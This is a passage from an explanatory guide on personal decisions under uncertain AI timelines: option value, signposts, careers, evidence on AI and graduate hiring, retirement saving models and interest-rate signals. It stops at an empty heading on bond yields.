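A planner may also be able to postpone the choice. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) explain how firms should value the chance to wait for better information before making an investment they can't undo.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 to build a factory that would make one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

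If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100 today, which leaves a profit of $300. If it waits a year, it can build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850, and the value today of that plan is

0.5 × 850 / 1.1 = $386

Waiting is worth $86 more, even though the firm gives up its first year of sales. The usual advice to invest whenever expected benefits exceed costs would have led it to build too soon. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

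The firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales it would miss by waiting then matter more than the risk of a fall in price. It should also build at once if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. It would have no reason to wait if it could later sell the factory for what it had paid.

The student can do a similar calculation with the revised payoffs and a 30% chance of an early arrival. The sprint then has an expected value of 7.4 and the slow investment 7. Suppose a year's news has a 70% chance of indicating the correct scenario. If it indicates an early arrival, the probability of one rises to 50% and the student sprints. If it indicates a late arrival, that probability falls to about 16% and they invest. Choosing after the news has an expected value of 9.5, so the information is worth about 2.1 before subtracting the loss from delay.

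With the original payoffs, the same news would have no value. Even a 50% chance of an early arrival is far below the break-even probability of 91%, so the student would invest whatever the news was. Waiting for information is worthwhile only if something the planner could plausibly learn would change the decision.

More uncertainty makes an option more valuable, but it also makes people less willing to use it. When oil prices fell and became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill, but spent less on developing oil fields. Pindyck thinks the uncertainty may explain both. A planner who is unsure about AI can do something similar by paying a little to keep a choice open, for instance by reserving a place on a course that allows students to defer.

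### Planning for the scenario where choices matter most

People who work on AI safety often advise each other to plan for the scenario in which their choices would make the most difference, even if it isn't the most likely one. The advice follows from expected value. If Δ is how much better a sprint is than a slow investment in a given scenario, the sprint's overall advantage is

p × Δ(soon) + (1 − p) × Δ(later)

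A scenario in which both plans do equally well adds nothing to this sum, however likely it is. With the original payoffs and an 80% chance of an early arrival, the slow investment still wins, 10 to 4.4, because the student can do much more if AI arrives late.

Safety researchers usually use the same reasoning to argue for preparing for an early arrival. A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier tries to quantify this for a master's degree in public policy. The degree takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes the graduate 40% more effective in each year from then until the end of 2036, after which it has no effect. The post takes Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen and adjusts them for how much one person could influence events in each period.

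| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier for influence | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the multipliers, getting the degree is slightly better. Someone who starts work immediately is present for 60 points' worth of decisions through the end of 2036. The graduate misses the first 15 points but is 40% more effective for the other 45, for a total of 63. With the multipliers, the graduate still gets 63, but the person who started immediately gets 90.

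The post says its multipliers may be "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But the degree is the worse choice as long as the early period's multiplier is above 1.2, so the exact figure of 3 hardly matters. The assumed 40% gain in effectiveness from the degree matters more. If the degree doubled the graduate's effectiveness, the two choices would tie even with a multiplier of 3.

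It is also unclear whether the early period deserves a higher multiplier, because a late arrival gives a movement more time to grow. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. Each person would make up a smaller share of the effort, but someone who recruits others today would have influenced much more work by the end.

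Forethought's two researchers also show how fragile such estimates are. They separately estimated the chance of a near-best future if humanity avoids an AI takeover and AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. One got 0.21 and the other 0.044, almost a fivefold difference. Both ranked 2035 above 2027, but they warn that they could easily have ranked them the other way on a different day.

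Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner who compares several scenarios and picks the one where they seem to have the most influence has probably overestimated that influence. GiveWell's formula shows why a more impressive claim can deserve less weight. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the likely error in a claimed value X is as large as X itself, the adjusted estimate is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 then counts as 0.5, a claim of 3 as 0.3, and a claim of 10 as about 0.1.

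A government official drafting an AI law this month has good evidence that their choices matter now, but most people have much weaker evidence. They can test their plan by repeating the calculation, assuming they have equal influence in every scenario. If the recommended plan changes, it depends on the influence estimates, which then deserve at least as much scrutiny as the timeline.

A policy paper aimed at a late arrival of advanced AI can wait, since there will be time to write it if AI turns out to be slow. Some people say the same of all work aimed at a late arrival, but a degree or a movement needs years to develop, and extra effort at the end can't replace those years.

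### Signposts

A planner can decide in advance which observable event, called a signpost, would make them switch to another plan. Deciding early makes it less tempting to react to every new forecast or to explain away bad news.

The break-even probability shows how informative a signpost needs to be. Suppose the student uses the revised payoffs, puts the chance of an early arrival at 20% and therefore invests. They choose as a signpost that AI agents complete 80% of OpenAI's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks by the end of 2027, up from 35% in October 2026. They guess that this has an 80% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming soon and a 25% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the chance of an early arrival becomes

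(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.44

which is above the break-even probability of 29%, so the student should switch to the sprint. Most such alarms would be false, because even after the signpost there is a 56% chance that AI arrives late. The switch is still right, since the sprint is worth so much more if AI comes early. Under the original payoffs, the student would need much stronger evidence. The event would have to be about 38 times as likely before an early arrival as before a late one, and few real events are that informative.

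Changing plans also has a downside. If every switch loses the student 1 unit, they should start the sprint only when the probability rises above 32%, and go back to investing only when it falls below 25%. Between those figures, they should stay with whatever they are doing. Economists call this persistence hysteresis. Pindyck mentions it as a reason foreign companies that start selling in the United States when the dollar is strong may stay after it weakens.

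A usable signpost needs a date, a named source and a specific response. It also needs a rule for missing data, because the source may publish nothing for months, as happened with METR's chart in 2026. The signpost must also appear early enough for the planner to respond. One that appears six months before transformative AI is of little use to someone who needs two years to retrain.

Signposts can also track things other than AI progress. The student's payoffs are guesses too, so the student could decide to lower their estimate of the sprint's value if they haven't found a research supervisor within six months. Whether they have found one is much easier to observe than a change in the date of transformative AI.

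### When waiting costs too much

In the student's calculation above, waiting a year for news raised the expected value from 7.4 to 9.5, but the calculation did not include any harm from the delay. Suppose waiting makes the sprint less valuable if AI arrives soon, but doesn't change the payoffs if AI arrives late. Waiting is then worse than starting at once if the delayed sprint is worth less than about 10, half its original value. That could easily happen if there are only two or three years left in which to be useful.

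Pindyck describes similar costs of delay for firms, such as missed income, competitors entering the market first, or an expiring lease. The higher these costs, the less the option to wait is worth. If they are high enough, the firm is effectively choosing between investing now and never investing, and it should go back to comparing expected values.

Waiting can also fail because no useful information arrives. The firm can learn how the price of widgets changes without building a factory, but the student finds out whether they are good at research mainly by doing some. A year spent reading forecasts would leave that question, one of their most important, unanswered. They would learn more from a three-month project, which they could do without leaving their course.

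If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until the events have begun, a student who waits for forecasters to agree before choosing will use up the years a degree would have taken without earning one.

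## Choosing education and work

Someone choosing a career mainly to earn a living has to get by in every scenario, including one where little changes for decades. If they mainly want to influence how AI develops, they can reasonably give more weight to the scenarios where their work would matter most.

### How automation can raise pay before it lowers it

AI usually takes over some of a job's tasks before it can do all of them, and workers who do the remaining tasks can become more valuable. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made this argument in an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded in May. Suppose a task takes up a share s of someone's working time and AI makes it k times as fast. Their output then rises by a factor of

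A = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Todd estimates that radiologists spend a third of their time analysing images. If AI doubles the speed of that work, they get 20% more done. Even if AI made the analysis instantaneous, they would get only 50% more done, because they would still have to talk to patients, work with colleagues and deal with faulty machines.

Whether employers then want more workers or fewer depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If the whole saving goes into lower prices, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of A^(e − 1), where e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a 20% gain in output per worker (A = 1.2), employment falls by 9% if e is 0.5 and rises by 20% if e is 2. Todd expects accountants to be closer to the first case, since most people need their accounts done only once a year.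 He thinks people would buy far more software, healthcare and travel if these were cheaper. But once AI can do the whole job, higher demand no longer helps the workers.

Pay also depends on how easily other people can enter the occupation. London taxi drivers once had to memorise the city's streets, which kept their numbers down. By Todd's figures, ride-sharing apps tripled the number of drivers and cut their pay by about 20%.

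### Radiologists and bank tellers

Todd's main example of the rising phase is US radiologists, whose numbers have grown and who, he estimates, earn about $500,000 a year on average. Tawil (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *The AI Labor Debate*, also notes that demand for radiologists has grown. Geoffrey Hinton says his forecast failed because cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, which fits an elasticity above 1. But an ageing population needs more scans anyway, so the growth doesn't show how much AI contributed.

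Bank tellers went through both phases. Todd says that cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. If his figures are right, the number of branches must have more than doubled. Lower running costs were probably not the only reason, because US lawmakers also loosened limits on where banks could open branches.

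Teller employment fell only after smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch. A teller who had watched only cash machines would have missed the technology that eventually threatened the job.

The rising phase could be much shorter with AI. Todd imagines an AI that does 0.5% of a job in the first year and eight times as much each year after that. It does 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and practically everything in the fourth. A worker who first noticed the AI in the second year would have about two years to retrain.

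Future wages could depend heavily on whether AI can do the last few tasks. Todd describes an Epoch AI model in which AI goes from doing 10% of all economically important tasks to doing 100% in the early 2030s. Average wages rise tenfold, then crash several years after full automation. If AI never gets past 99%, wages keep rising because people move into the remaining 1%. Todd doesn't know which outcome is more likely. Even the better one depends on people being able to move into the remaining jobs.

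### Evidence on entry-level hiring

People who have not yet started work may be hit first, because an employer can shrink a team by hiring fewer juniors, without dismissing anyone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in records from ADP, a US payroll company. They followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

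Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

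In one version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' analysis, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. Education could explain the gap instead of AI, or AI could be affecting employment most in graduate occupations, if it is best at what people learn at university. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

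#### Interest rates or AI

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022. The rise tracked interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Once the researchers controlled for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. But many new graduates can't claim unemployment insurance, so these records largely miss the group that Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about. Frank and colleagues also examined over 10 million LinkedIn profiles to cover this gap, and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

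Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau comes closer to blaming AI in *You're (not) Hired*. He finds that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and he attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. But hiring dropped immediately after the release, when few firms could have replaced anyone with the first ChatGPT. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also describes the timing as surprising. It notes that in an earlier version of the payroll study with extra controls, the decline became notable only in 2024, when an effect from AI was more plausible.

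Employers might have cut hiring early because they expected better AI. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this by showing employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers came to expect more automation, but they did not change their hiring plans.

Another possibility is that new graduates suffer most whenever firms stop hiring, because their older colleagues already have jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes this objection to estimates of entry-level job losses. A general hiring slowdown is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where fewer people start work at 22.

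#### Unemployment among graduates

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment rate in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. If AI were shutting graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should have jumped.

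Both results could be right, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is outside the exposed occupations but not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also excluded people who were still enrolled, so they would miss graduates who stayed on for another degree. But if many graduates were moving to other kinds of work, the share entering the usual occupations for their degree should fall, and Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* finds little change in that share.

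The British evidence is also mixed. FE News' *Graduate Job Prospects Shaped more by the Economy and Public Sector Funding* (2026) reports that unemployment 15 months after graduation rose from 6.2% to 6.8%, mostly because of the wider economy. Programmers, management consultants and graphic designers were among the occupations with the largest declines. Recruitment rose in accountancy, financial analysis and law, although these jobs are also often listed as threatened.

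A student who graduates next summer faces a harder search in some occupations, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for someone who graduates in 2030, because lower interest rates could bring back jobs lost when rates rose, but not tasks that AI had taken over. The gap in the payroll data kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is some evidence that AI contributes.

None of this is a good reason to avoid exposed subjects. Frank and colleagues report that, after ChatGPT came out, graduates who had taken more courses in skills exposed to language models found work faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations had higher starting pay. However, their data on first jobs end in 2024, and more employable students may have chosen those courses. The difficulty of the work may matter more than the subject. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were about half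 a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring another junior when the tasks were complex.

### Three views on AI and work

Tawil divides the debate into three camps, which disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs it will create.

| Camp | When AI does many work tasks reliably | Creation of new work | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
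| Alarmed | Within 5–10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek |
| Patient | After more than 10 years | Moderate | Arvind Narayanan, Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | Views vary | Strong | Marc Andreessen, David Autor |

People who are alarmed about AI and people who expect slower change can each cite a test result from March 2026. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that take several days, the best system matched human quality on only 4.17%. The first result is more relevant to a worker who produces a series of separate documents, and the second to one who manages whole projects. AI has improved since then, so both scores understate what it can do now.

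Optimists about AI argue that it will make people richer and that they will spend much of the extra money on services they want a human to provide. Autor is more cautious than Andreessen, and thinks this could happen if institutions help workers gain new skills.

Even if the excited camp is right about the economy, many individuals could lose out. Tawil notes that telephone operators displaced in the 1930s struggled to find new work, as did US factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition. Research on retraining suggests that technical and health courses can raise pay, while courses in sales or services probably don't. But many technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

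Both camps could also be right at different times, if adoption stays slow for years and a breakthrough in reliability then speeds it up.

### Todd's scenarios and the skills he recommends

Todd plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives between 2028 and 2030. He describes AGI as AI that can do almost any job done at a computer. In the second, bottlenecks delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, adding computing power becomes too expensive and progress stalls, possibly for several decades. The more time people have, the more they gain from building skills and trying different kinds of work.

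He expects four kinds of skill to gain value as AI automates others:

- Skills that AI finds hard to take over completely, such as complex physical work or handling messy social situations.
- Skills that AI makes more useful. Software engineers who manage several AI agents report being busier than before, because someone has to review all the code.
- Skills whose results people would buy much more of at a lower price.
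- Skills that other people can't learn quickly. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have had large pay rises because there are too few of them. Diners may always want a human waiter at an expensive restaurant, but many people could learn the job.

These traits only show how the value of a skill might change, so people also need to consider what it is worth today. Todd would not tell a student who could become a consultant to retrain as a plumber, because the consultant earns much more now and the plumber could take a long time to catch up.

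How long a consultant would keep earning more than a plumber depends on how fast their pay changes. Suppose the consultant starts out earning 80% more, roughly the 2024 gap in median US earnings between graduates and people who stopped at high school (FII Institute, 2026). If consultants' pay fell by 3% a year and plumbers' pay rose by 3%, they would earn the same after about ten years. If the changes were 10% a year, it would take under three years, less time than many people need to qualify as a plumber.

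The comparison also assumes that the student gets a consulting job, which British graduates are finding harder to do. Todd advises looking for office work that depends on management, social skills or messy problems. He thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone who was already unsure about university, although robots may eventually do that work too. He also recommends getting good at learning quickly and changing direction, because he expects the most valuable skills to keep changing.

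### Influencing AI: large bets or slow investment

Some people who work on AI policy think the next one to four years will be so decisive that each person has time for only a few large bets. They expect most of a career's influence to come from a few short, unpredictable opportunities, as it did for many people who worked on pandemics in early 2020. On this view, a six-year PhD takes too long. They also think newcomers can catch up quickly, because many AI policy questions are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start.

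Todd thinks most students should plan for a somewhat later date. Someone with ten years' experience and an influential government post might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student who prepares for such a post may be too late, but could still do more good on average.

The choice depends on two rates. Suppose someone's ability to help grows by a share g each year they spend preparing. The value of any given ability falls by a share d each year, because AI may arrive first and because more people start working on the problem. Another year of preparation is worthwhile if

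(1 + g) × (1 − d) > 1

| Person | Yearly growth in ability | Should stop preparing if value falls faster than |
|---|---|---|
| Student who could help 100 times as much in ten years | 58% | 37% a year |
| Student who could help 10 times as much in ten years | 26% | 21% a year |
| Senior official | 5% | 5% a year |

Toby Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is equivalent to a loss of about 4% a year. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at about one half, which is equivalent to 13% a year. Both students should keep preparing under either forecast. The official should act now under Kokotajlo's forecast and has little to gain from waiting under Ord's.

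The answer changes if early work is especially influential. The previous section's calculation about a public-policy degree assumed that work before 2029 is three times as influential as work in the following four years. If that advantage fades over about three years, work loses 31% of its influence each year. Including Kokotajlo's forecast raises the loss to 40% a year, and even the more promising student should start now. The case for large bets therefore depends heavily on this extra influence.

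Both sides also draw on the careers of people who succeeded, but few people who join a government reach an influential post within ten years, and few newcomers become leading experts within one year. A student should use a realistic estimate of their own progress rather than Todd's factor of 10 or 100.

The choice depends on existing skills as well as age and seniority. Todd says AI organisations lack managers, accountants, recruiters, communicators and policy staff as well as researchers. An experienced accountant could move to one of them within months and return to ordinary accounting if the job didn't work out. A 20-year-old with no speciality has less to offer now and would gain more from training.

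For people who want to move quickly, Todd suggests taking a short course on the main problems, then asking people at suitable organisations how to become a strong candidate within three months. He also suggests applying for both jobs and fellowships, which last from three months to two years, and producing a piece of work to show employers. He admits that competition is fierce. 80,000 Hours exists partly to steer people into this work, so its examples of quick career changes probably aren't typical. Anyone with a job can take all these steps before resigning.

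### Leaving a degree early

Consider a student who has two years of a degree left in the summer of 2027 and is thinking of leaving to work. Suppose a year's fees equal half a year's pay for someone without a degree, and graduates earn 80% more than non-graduates. Staying then costs three years of non-graduate pay, two in lost earnings and one in fees. The graduate recovers 0.8 of a year's non-graduate pay each year, so it takes almost four years to make up the cost.

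The 80% gap overstates what a degree adds, because people who finish degrees differ in other ways from those who don't. So the table also shows results for a 40% gap. Its figures are the total gain from staying rather than leaving, ignoring interest.

| AI progress | How long graduates keep earning more | Gain from staying, 80% gap | Gain from staying, 40% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Not at all after graduation in 2029 | −3 | −3 |
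| Slow | Until 2034 | +1 | −1 |
| Stalled | For 30 years | +21 | +9 |

Leaving saves three years' pay if progress is fast, perhaps just before savings become most useful, but could lose 21 years' pay if progress stalls. If those were the only two possibilities, leaving would break even at an 88% probability of fast progress with the larger gap and 75% with the smaller one. If progress is slow, the choice is close enough that the student's own circumstances should decide it.

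The time left on the degree matters too. With the 80% gap, a student with one term left needs the higher pay to last only about a year after graduation, so finishing makes sense under almost any forecast. A student with three years left needs it to last nearly six years, until about 2036.

#### A leave of absence or withdrawal

A leave of absence usually keeps a student's place open for a fixed period, while someone who withdraws may have to apply again. A student who takes a year's leave and then returns starts earning a graduate's pay one year later. If AI progress stalls, that delay costs 0.8 units, compared with 21 for withdrawing. If progress is fast, the student can still withdraw at the end of the year and will have lost nothing by taking leave first.

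The value of this option depends on its terms, which differ between universities. Before leaving, the student should get written confirmation of how long the place stays open, whether credits expire, and whether a scholarship will resume. They should also ask whether the absence triggers loan repayments or affects a visa. Some people who intend to return never do, so it helps to agree a return date in advance.

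A student with a job offer at a graduate salary loses little by leaving before they finish their degree, until they need another job and meet employers who insist on one. For someone who wants to influence AI, an offer to do useful work in 2027 could be very valuable if AI progresses fast, because the degree would come too late. A student who leaves without an offer might spend much of the year applying, so a summer fellowship would be a safer first step.

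#### Signposts for returning

The most useful signposts are close to the student's own decision. Before the student leaves, the main one is a signed job offer. During the year, the student can see whether the employer wants to keep them and whether their tasks are getting harder or being handed to AI. They can also ask their department how many of last year's graduates found graduate jobs, and whether employers in the field have started hiring people without degrees.

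Brynjolfsson and colleagues regularly update their employment figures, which can help show what caused the hiring slump. If interest rates fell substantially and young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI still didn't recover, AI would become a more likely explanation. But that alone would be a poor reason to withdraw from a degree, because a job market that is weak for junior graduates might be even worse for people without degrees.

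A workable rule is for the student to return to university when the leave ends unless the employer has offered a longer contract and the student has seen similar employers hire people without degrees for the next job up. If this evidence is missing or unclear by the university's deadline, the student should go back.

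## Saving, borrowing and investing

Savings can pay for retraining or a long job search, but most long-term saving is for a retirement that may be decades away. Whether saving for retirement still makes sense depends on what money will buy by then and who will still earn a wage.

### The dispute over retirement saving

In January 2026 Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and thinks AI and robots will eventually produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want. Musk admits he is more optimistic than most people, and he runs companies that build AI and robots.

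The columnist Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, replies that people need savings in every scenario she thinks likely. If AI resembles railways or electricity, growth will stay close to its usual pace, and retirees will still pay people to look after them. If AI is more powerful and cures cancer, people will live longer and need savings for more years. If the data centres don't pay off, the stock market could fall and take years to recover. Schrager concedes that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but thinks nobody should base a retirement plan on that.

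Her argument is stronger on whether to save than on how much. In her two optimistic scenarios the stock market does well, so each dollar saved grows more. Over 30 years, a dollar grows 4.3-fold at 5% a year above inflation and tenfold at 8%, so someone who could count on the higher return would need to save less than half as much to reach the same sum. She also leaves out a scenario in which the market does well but most people lose their wages.

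One rule of thumb among people who expect transformative AI is to multiply their usual retirement saving by the chance that it does not arrive before they retire. Someone who puts that chance at 40% would save 40% of the usual amount. People who expect AI to take their job soon are an exception to the rule.

Others who expect drastic change within a few years still save as usual. They argue that their savings will make no difference if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, and will matter most if AI turns out to be no more important than the internet. This follows the advice to plan for the scenario where choices matter most, which here is slow progress. But it ignores what people give up to save. A person who skips a holiday to save money misses the holiday even if the money proves useless.

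There is also a case for saving more than usual. If AI does most jobs, wages may fall while the companies and machines that replace workers become more valuable. People would then live on what they own, and they would need to have bought it before wages fell.

### How far to cut saving

A simple model can test the scaling rule. Suppose someone divides wealth of 1 between spending now and a share s saved for later. They earn no interest, have no later income, and care equally about both periods. Their satisfaction is the logarithm of what they spend, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount. With probability p the savings turn out to be useless. The person chooses s to maximise

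log(1 − s) + (1 − p) × log(s)

At the best choice, an extra dollar does as much good now as it is expected to do later. That means 1/(1 − s) = (1 − p)/s, which gives

s = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Chance that savings prove useless | Best share to save | Share under the scaling rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 80% | 17% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% |

At p = 50%, saving falls from 50% of wealth to 33%, a cut of a third. The scaling rule would cut saving by half, which is too much, because the less people have saved, the more each dollar would be worth to them in old age if the money did turn out to matter.

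More cautious people should cut their saving even less. Economists often describe caution with a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic satisfaction and higher for people who fear poverty more. The best share of wealth to save, s, then satisfies s/(1 − s) = (1 − p)^(1/γ). If γ is 3 and p is 50%, the person saves 44% of their wealth.

The rule also assumes that transformative AI would always make savings useless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it arrives before they retire, but that savings would become useless in only half of those cases. Their p is 30%. With the model, they would save 41% of their wealth, compared with 20% under the scaling rule, which uses the full 60%.

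### When savings have to replace wages

The direction can reverse if AI might take away later income. Suppose the second period includes some years of work, and that the person normally expects to earn 0.5 in it, half of today's wealth. With no risk from AI they save 25%, which lets them spend 0.75 in each period. Now let q be the chance that wages vanish and the person has only their savings. They maximise

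log(1 − s) + (1 − p − q) × log(s + 0.5) + q × log(s)

| Chance that savings prove useless | Chance that wages vanish | Best share to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 30% | 27% |

In this example, AI is a reason to save more whenever q, the chance of losing wages, is more than half of p, the chance that savings prove useless. Someone who saved 25% and then lost their wages would have a third of the spending they had planned on, so an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to them as in the normal case.

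The table also shows that if a person's wages are safe, a 50% chance that savings prove useless is enough to justify saving nothing, because the later wage would cover their needs. Given the same forecast, a tenured civil servant could therefore reasonably save less while a freelance translator saves more.

A higher return on savings would raise these figures, because each saved dollar would buy more while the later wage stayed the same. If savings doubled in value by the second period, the person with no risk from AI would save 37.5% instead of 25%. In the first model, which has no later income, the return doesn't affect how much the person saves. Each saved dollar buys more, but the saver needs fewer of them, and with logarithmic satisfaction the two effects cancel exactly.

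The cost of guessing wrong is easier to estimate than p or q. Suppose a 35-year-old stops saving $5,000 a year for ten years because they expect Musk to be right, and progress then stalls. If savings earn 3% a year above inflation, they will have about $110,000 less at 67, in today's money. To make that up, they would have to save an extra $3,600 a year from age 45 to 67. Many people could afford that if they kept their jobs, but many of those who lost their jobs could not.

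### What interest rates should show

Investors who expected transformative AI would change what they save and borrow, so interest rates ought to contain some evidence of their expectations. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of people's spending and ρ is their impatience, which includes the risk that they won't be alive to spend the money. The term σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2.

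People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, which raises interest rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. People who expect to die also have no reason to save, so fear of extinction raises rates too. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, shows that in such a model bond prices cannot show whether investors expect extinction or unlimited abundance.

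In the post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

The figure of 31% assumes that investors are certain, however. Uncertain investors would move long-term rates much less. Suppose there is some chance that 30% growth starts in ten years, and that otherwise growth stays at 1%. The same formula gives these yields, or annual returns, on a 30-year inflation-protected bond:

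| Chance of explosive growth | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 75% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

The bond's price is an average of what its payment is worth in each scenario. If growth explodes, the payment is worth almost nothing to a buyer who is already rich, so a 25% chance of an explosion lowers the price by only about 25%. Spread over 30 years, that adds one percentage point to the yield. The chance of explosive growth implied by a 3% yield therefore depends on what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody knows. The implied chance is 45% if the yield would have been 1%, 25% if it would have been 2%, and zero if it would have been 3%.

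### Reasons rates might not rise

The formula works only if growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. That might not happen if AI creates new things to buy. In 1900 no amount of money could buy antibiotics, and a rich person in 2040 might badly want treatments that don't exist today. In the discussion under *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one commenter agrees that investors' beliefs therefore can't be read directly from rates, but still considers low rates some evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, since most people who expected to be much richer would probably value an extra dollar less.

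Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth follows a bell curve with variance v, the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − v/(2σ²)

If σ is 1 and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by two percentage points. People who care only about how they compare with their neighbours would have no reason to save less if everyone got richer together.

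*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts high interest rates for a different reason. In its model, a household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth before then. They will lend only at a rate that compensates them for the claim on future AI labour they give up. If shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Because every household saves more, none ends up with a larger share. A weakness of the model is that it treats the extra saving only as a contest for shares, when some of it would pay for data centres and might bring AI sooner.

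Short-term rates have been nowhere near those levels. According to Dolan's *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, central banks' policy rates were falling below inflation in May 2026. Either few households expect what the model assumes, or those that do aren't acting on it.

A later model by Maresca predicts the opposite. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Because the two predictions differ so much, almost any level of interest rates is compatible with some theory of transformative AI.

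### What yields have done

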